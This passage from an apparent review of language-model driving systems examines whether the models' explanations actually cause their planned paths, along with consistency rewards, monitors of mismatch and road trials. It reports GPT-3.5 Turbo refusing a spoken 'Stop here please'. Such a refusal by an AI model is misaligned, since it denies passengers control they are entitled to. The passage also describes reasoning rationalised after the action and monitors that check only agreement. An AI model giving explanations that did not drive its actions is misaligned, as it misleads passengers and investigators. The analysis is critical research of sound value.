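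Here $z_K$ is the last part, the decision, and "do" marks text that was deliberately changed rather than written by the model. The left side is the probability of path $a$ after the change. The right side multiplies the probability of each decision the model could reach from the new text by the probability of path $a$ given that decision, and adds up the results. The observation and the earlier text appear only on the left, so once a part has been replaced, nothing before it can influence the path.

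No useful driving model could satisfy this literally. The decision "turn right" doesn't include the position of the kerb or the car's speed, so a planner given only those words could not steer round the corner. A more practical definition would let the text determine the manoeuvre and the images determine its exact shape.

Testing for faithfulness directly means overwriting text again and again, which is impractical during training. Foutter and colleagues therefore use agreement as a substitute. They check five pairs: image and scene description, description and justification, justification and decision, decision and path, and justification and path. Each check $R$ gives 1 if the pair is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and the results are multiplied:

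$$\mathcal{F} = \prod_{(u,v)} R(u,v)$$

A single inconsistent pair makes the product zero.

They prove that a mechanistically faithful model must always score 1. In such a model, the decision alone determines the path, so if the decision is to turn right, the path turns right and the two are consistent. The same argument applies to each earlier link. The justification affects the path only through the decision, so the justification and the path must also be consistent.

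The proof assumes that each step follows the *meaning* of the one before. A model's actions could depend entirely on its text and still contradict it, for example if the model turned left whenever it wrote "right". Such a model would meet the formal condition but fail the consistency check. ORION comes close to this, since warnings of a pedestrian made it plan to travel farther.

Agreement between a model's text and its path can't show that the explanation is faithful, because the model can score 1 even when it produces each separately from the same image of a red light. Disagreement can still show that an explanation is unfaithful in this sense.

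### Does better text come with better plans?

Foutter and colleagues first looked for a link between explanations and planned paths by comparing Alpamayo 1.5's outputs on 200 driving scenes before and after reinforcement learning. For each scene, they judged whether the explanation had changed and whether it had improved, then compared the errors of the two planned paths.

Sideways accuracy improved most reliably when the explanation had improved, but it also improved in some groups where the explanation was false both times or had become worse. When the two versions were similar, forward accuracy improved about as much whether or not the explanation fitted the scene. The researchers call the link inconclusive, which is fair because the 200 scenes were divided into six groups averaging 33 each, and a path can be closer to the human driver's without depending on the text.

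### Pinocchio

They then built Pinocchio, a model that takes an explanation and a path and estimates the probability that each of the five pairs is consistent. They assembled 40,000 examples in four equal groups: ordinary annotated drives, a driving model's own output, examples with one part swapped with another drive, and examples in which a language model had inserted a contradiction. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled every pair. On a sample of 100 explanations, it agreed with the majority of four human annotators 87 to 95 per cent of the time, depending on the pair.

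Pinocchio, which has four billion parameters, learned from those labels and reached a balanced accuracy of 87 per cent on new examples. The researchers then used it to train a driving model by reinforcement learning. The reward combined terms for small displacement error and correct format with the sum of the logarithms of Pinocchio's five probabilities. A single contradiction lowers this reward sharply. If all five probabilities are 0.9, the sum is about −0.5, but if one falls to 0.1, the sum drops to −2.7.

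They trained on American drives and tested on about 20,000 German ones. Gemini judged the consistency:

| Training | Displacement error | All pairs consistent | Decision matches path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 60.1% |
| Reward for accuracy only | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 73.6% |
| Reward for matching expert reasoning | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 78.3% |
| Reward from Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 82.5% |

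The paper's headline gains of 4 and 18 per cent are percentage points, measured against the third and second rows respectively, but the displacement error was about 4 per cent larger than with the reward for accuracy alone. Gemini also produced the labels that Pinocchio learned from, so some of the gain may come from learning what Gemini accepts as consistent.

Another version came closer to testing whether the reasoning affected the path. During training, it used replacement reasoning from stored examples to assess the quality of the model's reasoning. In 43.9 per cent of cases, all its pairs were consistent, about the same as with the reward for accuracy alone. This doesn't show whether its paths came to depend more on the text, because the judge read only finished outputs.

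In a harder test, Foutter and colleagues took 66 German scenes and used Gemini to add hazards such as a fire, a falling cyclist or a car driving towards traffic. They counted how often the model's text responded to the hazard, how often its path did, and how often both responded in a way that matched. The Pinocchio-trained model's text and path gave matching responses in five scenes (7.6 per cent), compared with three (4.6 per cent) for Alpamayo 1.5. Foutter and colleagues report this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but it is a difference of only two scenes.

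The Pinocchio-trained model responded to the hazard in its path in 21 scenes, compared with 10 for Alpamayo 1.5 and 16 for the model trained for accuracy alone. This is some evidence that it reacts better to rare hazards. But it responded in its text in only 12 scenes. If the two kinds of response were independent, they would overlap in about four scenes by chance, and the model's path and text gave matching responses in five. The true overlap may be a little larger, because the researchers counted only scenes where the two responses fit together. Still, there is little sign here that recognising the hazard in words led the model to change its path.

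### Rewards for agreement

NVIDIA's reward for agreement, which brought Alpamayo-R1's rate to 85 per cent, uses a simpler check, which Yu and colleagues rebuilt from NVIDIA's description. A program searches the text for known phrases and converts them into actions, then converts the path's speed, acceleration and curvature into actions from the same list. The text and path pass only if every action in the text also appears in the path, in the same order.

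The rebuilt check found only 9 of the 26 mismatches that people had identified in Yu and colleagues' 100 examples from Alpamayo 1.5, and it wrongly flagged 13 of the 74 matching pairs. The original check may work better. But if NVIDIA trained Alpamayo 1.5 with a similar check, the mismatches left after training would be mainly those the check misses.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WorkDrive*, used agreement as their only measure of quality in reinforcement learning. Their model drives through roadworks. It writes an explanation, chooses one of five steering actions, and then plans a path of 15 points on the camera image. The reward compares the chosen action with the average bend of the path:

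$$\bar{\kappa} = \operatorname{mean}\left(\frac{v_i \times v_{i+1}}{|v_i|\,|v_{i+1}|}\right)$$

where $v_i$ is the step from one point to the next. Each term is the sine of the angle between two successive steps. An average below 0.03 in either direction, or about 1.7 degrees per step, counts as going straight. From 0.08, about 4.6 degrees, it counts as a sharp turn. The model gets 1 point if the action matches the path, half a point if only the direction is right, and otherwise nothing. Output in the wrong format also gets nothing.

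Agreement rose from 80.2 to 100 per cent. The displacement error fell from 11.01 to 10.68 pixels and the collision rate from 11.5 to 7.0 per cent, although the reward measured neither. This suggests that making a model consistent can also improve its plans. However, the researchers didn't compare this training with the same amount of further training under a different reward, so some of the gain may have another cause.

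The reward also doesn't assess the explanation itself, only the steering action stated after it. A model can reach 100 per cent by making its path follow its stated action, or by learning to state whatever action fits the path it would have planned anyway. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to replace "steer left" with "steer right" and see whether the path changed. Neither this reward nor NVIDIA's requires that test, so both produce agreement between action and path without guaranteeing that the stated action determines the path, and the same is true of Pinocchio.

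Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge*, reward agreement between the model's reasoning and its final high-level action, rather than a path. Their model scored 97.2 per cent for consistency but chose the right action only 80.1 per cent of the time. Their training data also shows how reasoning and action can agree even when the reasoning did not lead to the action. A larger model chose each action first and then wrote reasoning to support it. The researchers then placed the reasoning before the action so that the driving model would learn to write it first.

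### Making the path depend on the words

SimLingo's training uses several instructions for each image, which makes people's instructions affect the path, but nobody has shown that the model's own commentary has the same influence. Developers could try the same method on a model's own decisions by pairing each image with several decisions and a suitable path for each. However, such a model could also act on its mistakes. Alpamayo 1.5 hit pedestrians after researchers gave it text that falsely described the road as clear.

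The most direct solution is to let the text alone choose the manoeuvre. When Wagner and colleagues built paths from the stated actions, agreement on individual actions rose to between 88 and 100 per cent. With this design, changing a stated action necessarily changes the program's instructions. LanguageMPC has a related design, in which the language model's choices set the controller's goals.

That link covers only the action, not the reason given for it. In Wagner and colleagues' prompt for the robot and general-purpose models, each action comes before its reason, so the written reason is too late to influence that action. The car would brake because of the text "decelerate slightly", but the sentence about the closed lane could still be a rationalisation.

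### Checking agreement as the car drives

Yu and colleagues look for mismatches while the model runs, without changing it. They collected 150 explanations and paths from Alpamayo 1.5 in AlpaSim and first judged the explanations alone. A third were unusable, mostly because they described something that wasn't there, such as a vehicle ahead that was really in the next lane. Explanations were reliable in 61 of 75 cases of lane keeping, but in only 16 of 42 lane changes.

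For the 100 reliable explanations, they tried three monitors. One was the rebuilt rule-based check. The other two asked a language model to rate how well the path fitted the text. One gave the model only the path's positions and speeds, while the other also included the car's distance from the centre of its lane, calculated from a detailed map.

Lane data from the map made the monitor more accurate. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would nudge left around a bin, but its path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading. The lane curved right, and within it the car moved from 0.96 metres right of centre to 0.54 metres left. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, the monitor wrongly flagged this pair as a mismatch without lane data but accepted it with lane data. Over all 100 pairs, lane data raised the number of mismatches found from 18 to 21 out of 26 and cut false alarms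 from 15 to 4.

Annotators also judged mismatched paths unsafe more often (7 of 26) than matched ones (2 of 74). The lane-aware monitor flagged all seven unsafe mismatched paths but missed the two unsafe paths that matched their text. It also flagged 18 of the 91 safe paths, because many mismatches are harmless. These rates are rough because only nine paths were unsafe. In a second set of 15 unsafe paths from hazardous scenes, ten did not match their text, and the monitor flagged seven of the 15.

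Speed is another obstacle. Alpamayo 1.5 makes a new plan ten times a second, while one of the large language models took almost four seconds to check a single plan. A specialised model that only chooses from a fixed set of answers took about a tenth of a second, but it raised 22 false alarms on the 74 matching pairs.

Raising an alarm only after two mismatches in a row reduces false alarms. For the smallest language model, on the 92 pairs with enough history, this raised the share of alarms that were correct from 58 to 88 per cent, but lowered the share of mismatches caught from 88 to 60 per cent.

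Like the rewards, the monitor checks only agreement and can't show a causal link.

It is also unclear what the car should do after an alarm. Switching to the action in the text would be a poor default for Alpamayo 1.5, because its planned path scored higher in most of the cases where the two disagreed on Wagner and colleagues' rare scenes. Yu and colleagues' results apply only to explanations that people had already found reliable, and a car on the road would need an automatic way to select them. Yu and colleagues suggest that an alarm could trigger a new plan or a cautious fallback, but they tested the monitor only on recorded outputs, so they don't know whether acting on its alarms would make driving safer.

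## Trials on real roads and studies of passengers

A simulator can pause until a language model has finished its answer, but traffic can't. At 15 m/s (54 km/h), a car travels 75 metres during a five-second decision and 1.5 metres during one that takes 0.1 seconds. Stopping takes further distance. If the car brakes at 6 m/s², the total is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2b} = 15t + \frac{15^2}{2 \times 6} \approx 15t + 19 \text{ metres}$$

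The car stops in about 20 metres with a delay of 0.1 seconds, and in about 94 metres with a delay of five seconds. DiLu needed 5 to 10 seconds per decision, so on a city street it would have hit almost anything that appeared in front of it.

Safety depends on the age of the images behind each plan, both on average and at worst. The number of plans per second doesn't measure this, because a system that works on several camera frames at once can deliver ten plans a second even if each plan is based on images half a second old.

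### A slow adviser and a fast planner

DriveVLM-Dual pairs a slow vision-language model (VLM) with a fast end-to-end driving system, which uses the VLM's path when one is available but doesn't wait for it. Tian and colleagues ran the two in a production vehicle, each on its own OrinX processor. The VLM took 410 milliseconds on average, during which a car at 15 m/s travels about six metres.

To reach that speed, they used only language models with fewer than 4 billion parameters and cut the number of image tokens by 75 per cent. They also used speculative sampling, in which a quick method guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them together. Combined with a revised form of compression, this reduced the time to write about 40 tokens from 328 to 130 milliseconds. Limiting the model to its 1,024 most common words reduced it to 71 milliseconds. That limit is an odd choice for a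 system meant to recognise rare objects, since their names are unlikely to be among those words.

The paper's main test results come from a different model with 9.6 billion parameters, so they don't apply to the one in the car. On nuScenes, the larger model paired with VAD had an average error of 0.31 metres, against 0.37 for VAD alone. It also had a reported error of 0.31 metres when paired with a simple network similar to AD-MLP, which plans from the car's own motion. Tian and colleagues take this as a sign that the design works with any planner. It may equally mean that seeing the road barely improves a planner's score on nuScenes.

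Chen and colleagues tested how long a language model's advice stays useful to a planner. In the nuPlan simulator, their system, AsyncDriver, scored 65.00 with its language model running on every frame, while GameFormer, the planner it builds on, scored 62.05. They also ran the language model at longer and longer intervals. When it ran only once, at the start of each 15-second scenario, AsyncDriver still scored more than one point above GameFormer.

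Advice that still helps after 15 seconds is more likely to be about the route and the layout of the road than about a pedestrian who has just stepped off the kerb, and it may not need a language model. When Chen and colleagues replaced the language model with ordinary network layers that had no training on text, the system scored 63.27 or 63.59, depending on the size of the layers. Running the language model once per scenario may therefore be no better than not having one.

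The comparison with rule-based planners is also weaker than it looks. Chen and colleagues ran PDM, a rule-based planner, and kept the 279 scenarios where it did worst. On these scenarios, AsyncDriver scored 65.00 and the best version of PDM scored 64.18.

The language model lets the planner follow commands. In one example, the instruction to stop slowed the car from 10.65 to 1.06 m/s in six seconds on an open road. But a command can take effect only when the language model next runs, so with one run every 15 seconds, a passenger might have to wait that long.

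### Writing less, or writing later

In NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, an action expert refines the path's 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature together in ten steps, rather than writing them as text. Writing them would take 128 tokens, or about 1.2 seconds at the 109 tokens a second that Tian and colleagues measured before their last improvements. In that time the car would travel about 18 metres. *Alpamayo-R1* gives the time saved as one reason for the design.

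The system can also have a plan ready before the text is finished, so the car doesn't have to wait for the text. The language model in Ghosh and colleagues' RAD-LAD can return a path in a single pass if time runs out, and Winter and colleagues' GridDriver computes a plan in 33 milliseconds, while a full sentence takes about 153. However, a sentence finished later can only explain the plan after the fact.

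NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Edge, the small model that writes an explanation only when needed, runs on DRIVE AGX Thor, the company's computer for cars. An AI-generated summary on NVIDIA's own page gives a delay of 160 to 190 milliseconds from camera image to trajectory, during which a car moving at 15 m/s travels 2.4 to 2.9 metres. The summary doesn't specify whether the delay includes the time for writing an explanation.

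Having the model write text only when a scene seems difficult lowers the average delay but not the longest one. Difficult scenes are often where a late plan is most dangerous. The model also has to recognise the difficulty before it has written anything about it.

NVIDIA acknowledges that shrinking a model can damage its reasoning, so it trained a separate model, AlpaJudge, to grade the explanations, choose training examples and provide rewards. But the experiments in *Alpamayo-R1* showed that better grades don't guarantee that the path matches the explanation.

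### Talk2Drive on a test track

The most detailed road trial tested Talk2Drive, a system that takes spoken requests from the driver. *LLM4AD* (2024) describes the system, which researchers at Purdue University installed in a 2019 Lexus. When the driver says something like "I'm really in a hurry now", speech recognition turns the words into text. The car then sends the text over a mobile network to GPT-4, along with the weather, traffic, speed limit and the driver's past feedback.

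GPT-4 writes brief reasoning about what the driver wants, then a few lines of code that change settings such as the target speed and how far ahead on its path the car aims when it steers. Before conventional software drives the car with these settings, a program checks that the code has a valid format and that the settings are possible and safe. It would block a target speed above the limit, for example, or a move left from the leftmost lane.

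Seven people tried the system on a proving ground in Indiana, which had a three-lane highway and a junction, and in a stadium car park. Someone always sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over. GPT-4 took about 1.2 to 1.8 seconds to answer, during which a car at 15 m/s travels 18 to 27 metres. *LLM4AD* describes this delay as acceptable for a request to drive more gently but entirely unsuitable for emergency braking.

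The main measure was how often people took over because they were dissatisfied. The researchers compared Talk2Drive with a program that reacted to keywords such as "accelerate" and "left". Each range covers three kinds of request, from direct orders to hints:

| Setting | Takeover rate, keyword program | Takeover rate, Talk2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.33–0.77 | 0.07–0.31 |
| Junction | 0.33–0.71 | 0.11–0.29 |
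| Car park | 0.07–0.67 | 0–0.24 |

Talk2Drive did better for every kind of request in every setting. The participants weren't told which system they were using, but they could probably guess, because a keyword program has no useful response to "I am going to be late for my work", while GPT-4 can infer that the driver wants to go faster. The result is good evidence that a language model understands indirect requests. But people took over when they disliked the car's response, so fewer takeovers don't mean the car was safer.

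Adding a memory of each person's feedback further reduced takeovers in the car park. The rates for three drivers fell from 0.14, 0.23 and 0.29 to 0.07, 0.08 and 0.18, respectively. This is only weak evidence that personal memory helps, because the test covered three people and one car park.

*LLM4AD* also reports that Talk2Drive drove better than human drivers on nearly every comparison, with "relatively safe" results in all scenarios, but its figures for left turns across oncoming traffic don't support that. When the car turned without yielding, the time to collision fell to between 0.89 and 1.04 seconds. For human drivers it was 1.14, and the researchers treat anything below 1.5 as unsafe. Yet Talk2Drive scored about 60 on these turns and the humans 56. The score gives no points for any time to collision below 1.5 seconds, so Talk2Drive was penalized no more than the humans for its shorter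 times, and its smoother driving put it ahead.

### Moving the model into the car

Cui, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On-Board Vision-Language Models for Personalized Autonomous Vehicle Motion Control*, replaced GPT-4 with a model of about 8 billion parameters that runs inside the vehicle, so requests don't depend on a mobile signal. Storing each weight in four bits made the model small enough for the car. The model uses the camera image as well as the request to set six numbers, three for the speed controller and three for the steering controller.

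*LLM4AD* reports another trial of this system with seven people. In the acceleration tests, the onboard model answered in 1.98 seconds and GPT-4o in 5.82. At 15 m/s, a car would travel about 58 metres further while waiting for GPT-4o. Even two seconds is far too slow for an emergency. Overall driving scores were almost the same, at 76.5 for the onboard model, 76.4 for GPT-4o and 75.6 for fixed controller settings.

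A separate score measured whether the system drove more cautiously or more briskly as the scene required, for instance in fog or at night. GPT-4o scored 71.3, the onboard model 60.9 and the fixed settings 60.0. The onboard model was three times as fast as GPT-4o in these tests, but it was hardly better than the fixed settings at adapting to what the camera showed.

Cui and colleagues report that their system reduced takeovers by 76.9 per cent in the best case. As with Talk2Drive, this figure measures satisfaction.

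### Thirty commands on a laptop

Newer models don't automatically solve the problem of delay. Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, ran Talk2Drive's software with four language models. The researchers, from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, spoke 30 commands into a laptop and recorded which driving script the model selected. No car was involved. The distances are for a car at 15 m/s:

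| Model | Average delay | Longest delay | Distance during longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 69 m |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 68 m |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 79 m |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s, without speech recognition | 105.1 s | 1,576 m |

The oldest model responded fastest on average. Gemini, which writes out its reasoning first, once took so long to answer that a car could have traveled a mile.

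Feakins and colleagues completed their test with only one model with built-in reasoning and abandoned a second because it was too slow. This is too little evidence for their conclusion that such models are entirely unsuitable for cars. Both are general models whose reasoning was not limited to suit driving, whereas Alpamayo writes only a short explanation. The experiment is better evidence against putting an unmodified chatbot between a driver and the steering.

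It also exposed failures unrelated to speed. When one of the researchers said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with that request. The other three models selected the script for stopping. In the Claude run, speech recognition returned nothing for "Slow down and move to the right lane", and the system selected a lane change to the left. Talk2Drive's safety check might not catch this, because moving left is a valid action if there is a lane there.

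The models selected the same script as Talk2Drive's keyword rules for 57 to 70 per cent of commands, but agreement with the rules doesn't mean the choice was correct. For "Please speed up", the keyword rule and all four models selected a lane change to the left. Feakins and colleagues present these cases as proof that such failures can happen, but thirty commands are too few to estimate how often they do.

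### Public roads and production cars

Several developers have tested language model drivers on real roads, but their published accounts contain few measurements of safety. The British company Wayve built LINGO-2 to drive and comment on its driving at the same time. Wood (2024), in *Wayve launches multimodal driving model Lingo-2*, reported in April 2024 that it was the first vision-language-action model tested on public roads. Being first does not show how well the car drove or whether its comments were true.

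Tian and colleagues released a video of DriveVLM-Dual driving in traffic and concluded that it is effective in the real world. Their description of the deployment compares models and processing times but does not give the distance driven or the number of takeovers or crashes. *Alpamayo-R1* includes road tests among its four kinds of evaluation and calls them a demonstration. A demonstration can show that a model runs fast enough to drive, but showing that its reasoning makes the car safer would require driving the same roads with the reasoning switched off.

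Even a trial without a single crash proves little unless it is long. If a car covers $n$ kilometres without a crash, the highest crash rate that is still plausible, at 95 per cent confidence, is about

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

A car that has driven 10,000 kilometres without a crash could still have a true crash rate of one every 3,300 kilometres, which would be a terrible record for a human driver. Takeovers and near misses are more common, so they give useful results sooner, but only if the developer publishes them with the distance driven.

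At least one large model, NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super, is licensed for commercial use. According to TMTPost's *英伟达发布Alpamayo 2 Super自动驾驶模型，开放商业授权助推Robotaxi规模化部署*, a Chinese news report from August 2026, carmakers, truck makers, suppliers and developers of self-driving systems may adapt the model and use it in commercial products. The report doesn't name any car or robotaxi that uses it commercially.

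A company could also use Alpamayo without putting it in a car. TMTPost lists labels for training data among the model's outputs, along with trajectories, chains of reasoning and answers about images. A carmaker might therefore use it to label recordings for training a smaller network that produces no text. A claim that a car was "developed with" such a model does not mean that the model chooses the car's path or that the car can produce explanations of its driving.

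### What people in the car are told

The Purdue trials changed how the car responded to people but didn't vary what it told them about its driving, so they can't show whether explanations make passengers trust a car more or whether that trust would be justified. A test would need to give passengers different explanations of the same drive, so that any difference in trust comes from the explanation and not from smoother braking.

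When Winter and colleagues ran GridDriver in a research car that a human drove, frequent text and too many icons overwhelmed the passenger. They switched to a small set of icons for actions such as yielding or following, and kept each sentence on the screen for at least two seconds. They also advise against repeating the explanation during a long manoeuvre. This is the developers' own observation, and they report neither the number of passengers nor a measure of trust.

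GridDriver's explanations are wrong often enough that the effect of wrong explanations matters. Winter and colleagues assessed the system's sentences on 200 nuScenes frames that an independent reviewer had checked against the camera images. The main statement was correct in 87 per cent, and the whole explanation was correct in 80 per cent. At that rate, a passenger who reads 20 explanations on a trip would see two or three with a wrong main statement. In one of the group's own recordings, the model attributed slowing down to a moving vehicle, but the cars around it were parked and construction had made the road a dead end.

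A mistake like that could make a passenger trust the car too little or too much. If the car slows down safely but its explanation is obviously false, the passenger may lose trust in good driving or take over unnecessarily. If the car is about to do something dangerous and its explanation is convincing, the passenger may wait too long to take over, and this error is harder to notice. Even people in the LLaDA survey, who could read the relevant law, sometimes valued advice that they didn't judge strictly lawful, and a passenger in traffic has neither the law at hand nor much time to check it.

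Trust alone is therefore a poor measure of an explanation. It is better to measure whether passengers trust the car more when it is driving well and less when it isn't. A study could show people the same safe and unsafe drives with true explanations, false ones or none, and record when they try to take over. False explanations that raise trust regardless of how the car is driving would score well on a trust questionnaire, but the takeover attempts would show that they don't help passengers recognise unsafe driving.

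Motional, a self-driving car company, developed a different approach with MIT. Their Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) can display concepts such as "Approaching Stopped Vehicle" or "Close to Cyclist". According to the company, the final decision depends only on these concepts, so the display shows what determined the car's action rather than a guess made afterwards.

If that is right, CW-Net has the link between explanation and action that most language model drivers lack, though its explanations come from a fixed list of concepts instead of free text. The concept names could still mislead, because the network might use the value labelled "Close to Cyclist" to carry other information, such as whether the street is narrow. Engineers could check by removing the cyclist from the images to see whether the value falls, and then by lowering the value directly to see whether the car stops giving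 the cyclist room.

### Explanations as official evidence

Existing rules on explaining automated decisions include the "right to explanation" in European data protection law and a British government framework. Both are too general to set requirements for autonomous driving, according to undated guidance published by the University of York. These rules also don't show whether a regulator or crash investigator has relied on a driving model's reasoning text.

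Feakins and colleagues tried to build a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, for a car that a language model helps to steer. They considered one danger, delayed steering, with two possible causes. The vehicle safety standard ISO 21448 covers the first cause, slow responses, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers the second, a model that doesn't do what people intend, such as one that refuses to stop.

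Feakins and colleagues could not complete either part of the argument, on slow responses or on refusals. The longest delays were too long. To address refusals, ISO/PAS 8800 suggests measures such as adversarial testing and specifying the values the system should follow, but a carmaker that buys access to a general model has no control over its training data and little ability to change the model. Writing "always obey a request to stop" in the prompt may not help, because the model might disobey that instruction too. They also found no clear account of how a safety monitor would work.

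Reasoning text would be weak evidence in such a safety case or in a crash investigation. Investigators could use the log to establish what the model wrote and when. If it wrote "stopping for the pedestrian" and the car accelerated, they would know that something had gone wrong between the text and the path. But they couldn't take the text as the reason for what the car did, because text and path often don't match in tests.

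They could do better with the model itself and a recording of everything it received. They could first rerun the moment unchanged, with the same random starting numbers for a model like Alpamayo, to confirm that the model produces the same path. Then they could remove the pedestrian, replace the sentence or change the recorded speed, one at a time, and see which change alters the path. Carmakers would have to keep the exact version of the model and the full camera data, which is much more than a line of text.
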